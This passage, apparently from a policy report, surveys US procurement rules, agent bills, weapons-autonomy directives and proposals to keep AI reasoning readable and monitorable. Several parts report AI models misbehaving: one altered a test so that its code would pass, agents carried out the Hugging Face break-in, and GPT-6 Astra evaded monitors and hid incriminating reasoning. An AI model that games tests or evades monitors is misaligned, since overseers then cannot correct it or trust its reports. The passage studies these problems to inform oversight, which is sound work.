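Purchasing terms also change faster than statutes. In autumn 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on buying AI, and OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced it the following April. Officials can therefore keep up with new designs, but a supplier that expects the terms to change again may not redesign its systems.

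### What the White House memoranda ask for

Four kinds of terms in OMB's current memoranda bear on design.

| Term | What agencies must seek | Designs that meet it easily |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | Systems that work with other suppliers' products and don't tie the agency to one company | Agents whose model, tools and stored memory can be replaced separately |
| Human review | Testing before use, and human oversight and intervention, for "high-impact" AI | Advisers, and agents that pause for approval |
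| Required behavior | Language models that answer factual questions accurately and act as nonpartisan tools | Models whose developers can adjust and measure their behavior |
| Explanation | Documents on training, risk reduction and test scores | Any well-documented model, including an opaque one |

The portability terms come from the 2025 purchasing memorandum, which also favors American AI, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). The terms could matter a good deal for agents, because an agent that has worked in an office for a year may have stored thousands of notes about how the office does things. If only one company's scaffold can read those notes, the agency can't easily switch to another company's.

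A companion memorandum covers human review. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* explains that high-impact uses include those that affect people's access to government services, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure. As in the EU's AI Act, the classification depends on how a system is used, so a program that only recommends denying a benefit can also be high-impact. Agencies can grant waivers but must report them publicly, which makes waivers somewhat less attractive.

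The terms on behavior and documentation come from a third memorandum, on "unbiased AI". GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that a model must not contain intentionally encoded political judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years. The required documents describe the model as a whole, so a supplier can provide them without being able to explain any single answer. The documentation requirement therefore gives little advantage to the readable designs that medical-device law rewards.

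Another memorandum, OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), limits agencies' room to request custom products by pushing them toward products already on the market. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026) reports closer scrutiny of agencies that choose customized contracts. This makes separate government versions of AI agents less likely. Agencies that want a particular feature will either persuade suppliers to add it to the ordinary product or go without it.

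### The Stop Rogue AI Act

OMB's memoranda cover AI in general. The Stop Rogue AI Act would add terms specifically for agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026, citing the Hugging Face break-in. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to write standards for agents within a year of the bill becoming law. According to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), they would tell organizations how to:

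- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word;
- watch agents in real time for data theft, for behavior outside approved limits, and for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads);
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

Sabin (2026) adds in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do and ways to evaluate their security and reliability. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work. Agencies would also have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

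These terms favor agents with their own identity and permissions. If an agent uses an employee's login and browser, the organization can't easily list it, or block it without also blocking the employee. An agent that starts hundreds of short-lived copies of itself would make the inventory hard to maintain. The terms don't favor less autonomy as such. An agent could pay invoices all night without human approval, provided that it was in the inventory, its log was intact and somebody could revoke its access.

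IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". A license plate would be a closer comparison, since the standards are more about identifying agents than certifying them, and they would be optional for most agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and would probably gain customers from it.

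There is no public sign of progress since the bill's introduction. Like the AI LEAD and RISE Acts, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first, and Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress this session. Some of its content could take effect even if the bill doesn't pass. NIST already has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities include research on agent security and identity, according to Executive Gov. Agencies could write the resulting standards into their contracts.

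### National security buyers and the supplier's off switch

For military and intelligence agencies, the main document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerable means someone can shape the system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives, and controllable means someone can monitor and correct the system. An AI agent can meet both definitions as well as an AI that only gives advice can.

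The memorandum affects architecture more through a clause about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A fixed copy of a model on the government's own computers meets this condition easily, but a model in the supplier's data center does not, because the supplier can update it or withdraw access. The clause also conflicts with some safety designs. Aguirre would require a kill switch on the most capable licensed systems, and under the memorandum the government would have to control that switch.

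As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "mission-critical applications", and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. This process is more demanding than a routine waiver, but an agency that depends on one company's model could probably justify an exception.

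The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions, including labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court.

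In June, Bynum (2026), a member of Congress, proposed an amendment that would bar Pentagon contracts involving AI unless the contractor supplied an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" and kept it up to date. This requirement would favor systems whose parts rarely change over agents that find and install new tools as they work.

### More review for weapons that choose their own targets

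The Pentagon has applied stricter review to more autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version of its rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected and normally needs neither approval. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are also exempt.

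A company with a drone that recognizes tanks could therefore avoid the senior reviews by having an operator choose each target. The drone and its trained model might be identical in both versions, just as Tesla's software was the same whether or not it fell under California's licensing rules. Here, though, the buyer runs the weapon itself and can inspect how it works, so changing only the label should be harder to get away with. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can easily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

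Outsiders can't tell how much the reviews have changed weapon designs. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the department was carrying out the reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

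The categories fit newer systems poorly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, one program could find targets, a second could rank them and a third could assign missiles, and none would meet the definition by itself.

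NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in June to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon's demand for autonomy is growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by October 2027. Extra reviews may not deter a supplier much when the Pentagon is trying to buy autonomous weapons in large numbers.

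### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

The directive limits what a machine may do without a person. The law article *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents working for the government should refuse illegal orders, and that the law should require developers to design them to refuse.

The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever instructs them and obey the law only when breaking it would do their principal more harm than good. A henchman resembles a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. The case for the proposal is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so liability does little to deter a henchman. Human employees also sometimes refuse illegal orders, and an agency staffed by henchmen would lose that check.

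The article proposes that agents have a general disposition to obey the law, backed by legal research and, in hard cases, advice from lawyers. Developers would not have to translate statutes into code, because language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. The core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law would matter most. The article leaves open exactly which laws to include and whether an agent may sometimes take an action it thinks might be illegal.

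Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes government role would first have to show that it follows the law. A buyer could test this by giving the agent the same instruction under different conditions. Suppose an official tells an agent to delete emails that a court has ordered the agency to keep. In the first version of the test, auditors review all deletions, and in the second, nobody does. A henchman might refuse only in the first, while a law-following agent would refuse in both. In a third version, the deletion is lawful because there is no court order, so the agent should comply. However, as with Cohen's planning agents, a capable henchman that recognized the test would pass it.

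Mistaken refusals would be a practical problem even for an honest agent. Suppose an agency gives its agents a million orders a year, of which 100 are illegal, and the agents refuse 95% of the illegal orders and 1% of the lawful ones. They would block 95 illegal orders and about 10,000 lawful ones, so 99% of refusals would be wrong. Officials would soon learn to override refusals. Sending each one to an independent lawyer would help, but it would mean paying for about 10,000 reviews a year.

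Another objection is that the company that trains the agent would gain influence over what the government can do. Lawyers often disagree about whether an order is legal, and until a court ruled, the agent's training would determine in practice whether the order was carried out. NSPM-11 is clearly meant to limit such influence, since it forbids suppliers to prevent the use of a system. But it also requires AI to comply with the law, and a refusal rule that the government wrote into its own contract would be much easier to defend than one the supplier imposed. The proposal is also narrower than the safeguards Anthropic wanted to keep, which could have blocked lawful uses too.

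The article argues that an agent able to understand a law and comply with it can have legal duties without having rights or being a legal person, though some readers will find it strange to place duties on software. A purchasing rule could avoid the question by requiring the supplier to deliver an agent that refuses illegal orders.

### The government's share of sales

Federal accounts don't list spending on AI agents separately, so individual contracts are the best guide to how much the government matters as a customer. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years, so it would average at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, the company put its annual revenue at $14 billion, based on recent sales, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of its revenue. That is well below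 the 5% at which the supplier in the example would redesign its product. Some civilian sales have brought in even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1.

These figures leave out contractors. A rule that covers the software that contractors use, as the Stop Rogue AI Act might, would affect far more of a developer's customers than a rule limited to agencies' own purchases. The $1 offers also suggest that developers value government customers for more than immediate revenue.

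Purchasing rules have more influence over companies that get much of their revenue from the government. Palantir, which builds software that connects other companies' models to an organization's data and tools, earned about 42% of its 2024 revenue from the US government. Logs, permissions and approval screens are mostly part of this kind of software, so federal buyers can probably change it much more easily than the leading models it connects.

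## Proposals to keep AI reasoning in readable text

Some researchers want rules that require leading AI models to keep reasoning in text that people can read. Unlike rules about logs and approval screens, these would concern architecture in the narrow engineering sense, because they would limit how engineers connect the layers of a neural network.

### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the computation runs through the network's layers once, in order, which limits how many steps the model can do in a row. The model can do more steps by writing out intermediate work, called its chain of thought, and using it as input for later tokens. For example, a small model that can't multiply 47 by 36 in one pass might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them to get 1,692.

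Developers can also have a model do more of the work in its internal numbers, which researchers call latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese". A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. A more radical design feeds the numbers from the last layer straight back into the first, and can repeat this thousands of times without producing a token. These designs appeal to developers because of their efficiency. A token chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it can hold thousands of numbers.

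Readable reasoning helps people supervise a model because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a model assigned to make some code work. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" the test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. Someone who checked only the test result would have seen a pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

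Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued that on hard enough tasks a standard model has to write out some of its reasoning, because it has no other way to carry a long calculation forward. They called this a fragile opportunity for AI safety. The chain of thought is not a complete record of what happens inside a model, and architectures with loops or fed-back states would let models carry out long calculations without writing down the steps.

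### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

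Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied that the company cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. He said the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and could do little in a single pass, so if his figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops, and his figure does not rule them out, because a model with 60 layers that run twice has the same depth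 as a 120-layer model.

When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model with less readable reasoning would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

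Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the decline comes from architecture. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether loops hide reasoning, and a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarizes his answer as no. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. Model strength is a good explanation for shorter reasoning, but a weaker one for reasoning that leaves out incriminating facts.

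Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) cautiously take the other side in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They find the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

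In September, Pachocki said that monitoring might become harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a November study with OpenAI colleagues, reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better text prediction in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

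Other companies have reported similar problems. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though the model's chain of thought remains legible. Anthropic has also raised concerns about its Mythos models.

In Europe, OpenAI has to tell a regulator about such changes. The 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a report to the AI Office. The report should describe new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability, as well as anything relevant to how well safeguards work. The code's example of the latter is a chain of thought that people find less legible. The code doesn't forbid a decline in monitorability.

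### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

Any limit on latent reasoning requires a way to measure it. The leading candidate is opaque serial depth, the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. A simplified version counts only layers. If a model with 100 layers reasons for 10,000 steps, its opaque serial depth is 100 when every step produces readable text and 1 million when none does.

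| Design | Longest unreadable run |
|---|---|
| Standard: writes a token at every step | 100 layers |
| Looped: runs all its layers twice, then writes a token | 200 layers |
| Latent: feeds its internal state back at every step and writes nothing until it answers | 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 layers |

The standard model also does a million layers of computation in total, but after every 100 layers it has to compress its result into a token, which people can read.

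*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth in rounds of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because four pairs become four sums, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. By this count, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662 at its maximum input length. Halving the input length would lower the figure by only 20. A model whose memory stores internal numbers between conversations has no such limit, since it can keep reading, processing and rewriting them.

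These figures are upper bounds and depend on the method. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers calculated a depth of 8,754 by hand and 11,268 with an automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts that a person would find. A legal cap of 10,000 would therefore allow the model under the first calculation but not the second. Redwood's researchers suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way, which should remove most of this problem.

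It is also hard to predict which ordinary designs a cap would favor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a fraction of its parameters for each token, and concluded that such models are probably shallower than others. But when other Google researchers did the same kind of calculation for the newer Gemma 4 family, they got 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version and 13,750 for a larger conventional one.

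The definition leaves open what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at that point, which requires a finished model to examine. Their other suggestion is to look at what training taught the model to produce there. Sheffield and colleagues turn that idea into conditions that someone can check before training begins. A point in the computation counts as readable if:

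- the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code;
- its developer has not added other kinds of output, such as raw internal numbers or blends of several tokens;
- its developer has not altered the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

For a standard model, they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

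L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and S is the length of the input in tokens. With 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token and an input of 131,072 tokens, the bracketed term is 56 + 17 + 17 = 90, so the depth is about 9,000. Running the layers twice raises the depth to about 18,000, and feeding the internal state back for 10,000 steps raises it to about 90 million.

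No open-weight model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. A limit of 100,000 would therefore be well above what ordinary models need, but a model that reasons latently at length would still exceed it. Looped models are harder to regulate because a developer can add loops a few at a time.

A measure that regulators can calculate before training can't account for much of what happens during training. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth under Redwood's definition stays the same. The measured depth can also be too high. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because of long sequences of very small operations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition.

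### A hybrid that a crude ban would misjudge

Google's DiffusionGemma mixes readable and latent reasoning. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, along with internal vectors that people can't read directly.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's depth both ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* If the vectors count as unreadable, the depth at 48 revisions is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model DiffusionGemma is based on. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its typical depth is about a third of this. If everything passed between revisions counts as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

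The researchers tested which figure was fairer by restricting the vectors so that each position in the block could carry only its eight most likely tokens. Scores on mathematics, science and coding tests did not fall. They also found that most tokens to which the model gave a substantial probability at a position were guesses at words that ended up there or nearby. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, but the order of its reasoning is harder to follow because any word in the block can change at any revision.

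A ban on passing internal numbers from one step to the next would have forbidden this model. Redwood's conditions seem to rule it out too, since they exclude blends of tokens. The evidence in its favor came from experiments on the finished model, so no one could have shown it to a regulator before training. A permanent exemption for diffusion models would also be a mistake. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much more opaque.

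Neither a ban nor a depth limit would distinguish agents from advisers. A forecasting program that reasoned latently would break the rule, while an agent that transferred money would comply if it wrote out its reasoning.

### What readable reasoning might cost

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra inference compute a developer needs if it replaces a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues use the term more broadly, for everything a developer gives up by keeping its models' reasoning readable, weighed against the benefit to society. They describe a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable designs, but each developer fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

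Proposals to keep AI reasoning in readable text include voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice among them depends on the size of the "tax", meaning the profit a company would lose by using readable reasoning instead of latent reasoning, which isn't written out as text. For example, if a product had revenue of $400 million a year and cost $100 million to run with latent reasoning, the tax would be the amount by which readable reasoning reduced its $300 million profit.

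| Running cost with readable reasoning | Profit | What might keep it readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as high | $280 million | A voluntary agreement |
| 3 times as high | $100 million | A law, since each company would gain a lot by defecting |
| 10 times as high | $600 million loss | An international agreement, since a country acting alone would lose the business |

Domestic policy could require government agencies to buy only models with sufficiently monitorable reasoning. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, however large the monitorability tax turns out to be. They also want outside researchers to work on controlling the designs that might replace today's, in case the effort to keep reasoning monitorable fails.

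A voluntary agreement to keep AI reasoning in readable text may well fail. In an informal survey, some technical AI safety researchers estimated how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reached roughly human-level generality. Their median answer was ten times, with enormous variation. One of the people who ran the survey thought latent reasoning would probably prevail if the efficiency penalty for staying readable were more than about threefold. The survey is weak evidence because it collected guesses about a technology that no leading developer has confirmed using at scale, but it doesn't suggest that voluntary agreements will be enough.

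The same author worried that a temporary success could backfire. If companies held back for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, they could apply all the computing power they had built up to the newly permitted designs, and capabilities might jump. There were also signs that reinforcement learning was making some chains of thought hard to decipher without any change of architecture. The author was undecided but leaned toward trying to preserve readable reasoning.

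### Disclosure

Disclosure costs developers much less than a ban. Davies and Bearman, also writing for IAPS, ask developers to report on:

- outside access to the raw chain of thought and to relevant details of the architecture;
- how readable the text is;
- how well it reflects the computation the model actually performed;
- how much harmful behavior the monitoring system misses;
- how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching the actions.

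Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reports all five, although each has been reported by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only in-house. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design much more easily before it has built a product around it. A third party would verify the figures, perhaps without seeing the designs, since it could interview employees and give them a way to report false figures. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

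Disclosure puts a company's reputation at stake, but the Astra episode suggests that this has a limited effect. OpenAI reported the decline, attracted considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

### Promising a result or promising a design

In August 2026, shortly before the reports about Astra, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed in an online discussion that AI companies commit to using a model internally only if it fails at difficult sabotage tasks, or gets caught, even when researchers try hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor in these tests could use any technique that the company uses in practice. Companies' risk reports currently depend heavily on the claim that a model can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors detecting it, and Hubinger thinks latent reasoning matters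 almost entirely because it could make that claim false. Defenders of new designs answer that better tools will let people read a model's internal states. If they are right, the tests should show it, so Hubinger thinks both camps can accept the rule.

As a performance standard, this would also cover declines in monitorability caused by something other than architecture, such as reinforcement learning or scale. A company that failed to meet the standard could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

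Researchers who replied to Hubinger wanted a commitment not to train latent-reasoning models, either instead of the test or alongside it. Their best argument is that the test comes after a company has spent months and a great deal of money on a model its staff want to release. Disputes about what counts as a fair test would then take place under pressure to approve the model. Changing the architecture would mean repeating the training run, so the company would be more likely to settle for a partial fix. A commitment about design applies before the money is spent. The researchers also pointed out that tests cover behavior already known to researchers, while readable reasoning sometimes reveals problems nobody thought to test for.

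The harm from a new design might also appear late. Suppose standard models can do tasks that would take a person 10 minutes without the models writing out any reasoning, and this limit doubles with each generation. A new design starts at 11 minutes, but its limit quadruples with each generation. The difference is only one minute at first. Two generations later the limits are 40 and 176 minutes, and by then the company may have committed itself to the new design.

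The other side answers that it will be easier to get a design withdrawn once there is evidence of harm than to get it forbidden on suspicion. DiffusionGemma supports this somewhat, since its design looked worse in theory than it proved in tests. The table applies three possible rules to the two models.

| Rule | Astra | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| No loops and no fed-back internal states | Forbidden, if the reports of loops are correct | Forbidden |
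| Depth no more than three times that of a comparable standard model | Probably allowed | Depends on whether its vectors count as readable |
| No undetected sabotage in tests | Possibly blocked, since it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors | Probably treated much like Gemma 4 |

The depth limit would probably have allowed the model whose monitorability fell, whatever caused the drop. The test might have blocked it, but OpenAI would have been judging a model it had already finished and wanted to sell.

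Some people who replied to Hubinger suggested combining the two commitments. Redwood's proposal includes a version of this, in which a significant increase in depth could prompt a new review of monitorability. If companies applied it to prototypes, a design like DiffusionGemma's could be approved if it did well at a small scale, before anyone paid for the full training run.

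## Bills that license powerful models or companies whatever their design

Lawmakers would have to rewrite a limit on loops or fed-back states as soon as engineers found another way to keep reasoning out of the text. They could avoid this by regulating the most powerful models, or the companies that make them, however the models work. Three federal bills take this approach, and California, New York and Illinois already have milder laws of the same kind.

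### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would have overridden them.

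| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Just introduced | Discussion draft | Revised version of a July bill |
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Release or internal use of a frontier model | Training compute, then company size (July text) |
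| Who evaluates | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| How the government stops a model | It withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | The Commerce Department issues an emergency order (July text) |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system, in which a company needs approval before each release. If officials take six months to review a model, a licensing law keeps it off the market for that time, whereas a law that only gives them the power to block a model lets the company sell it in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford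 to Sit on its Hands*, had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them.

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

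Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them, according to Hashim and colleagues. If CAISI barred a company from more than doubling its training compute each year, the company would turn to distillation and other methods that get more from each FLOP, as it might under a compute threshold. A limit on capabilities would treat all methods alike, but CAISI would need a measure of capability that both companies and officials accepted.

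CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict how a company uses its agents but not what it sells.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use 8 to 11 times as much compute by then. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

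### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Trahan wrote the first FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original has been in committee since 23 July. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers "foundation models" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines foundation models as models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A company's duties grow with its size, which is measured over the previous three years and includes its affiliates.

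| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo assessment by a licensed verification organization |

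A company that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident don't require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, and deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring.

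The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill would require it to consider gains in training efficiency, which are the main reason a threshold might need to be lowered.

### What the states already require

California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that Illinois legislators passed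 their bill in 2026, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released a June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act.

SB 53 puts little pressure on companies' choice of design. A company can write a safety framework for an agent, a predictor or a model with hidden reasoning, and California doesn't have to approve it. Any pressure would come mainly from the company's own promises. If it promised in its framework that monitors would read the model's reasoning, it would have to change the framework before switching to a design that made this impossible.

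### Anthropic's two proposals

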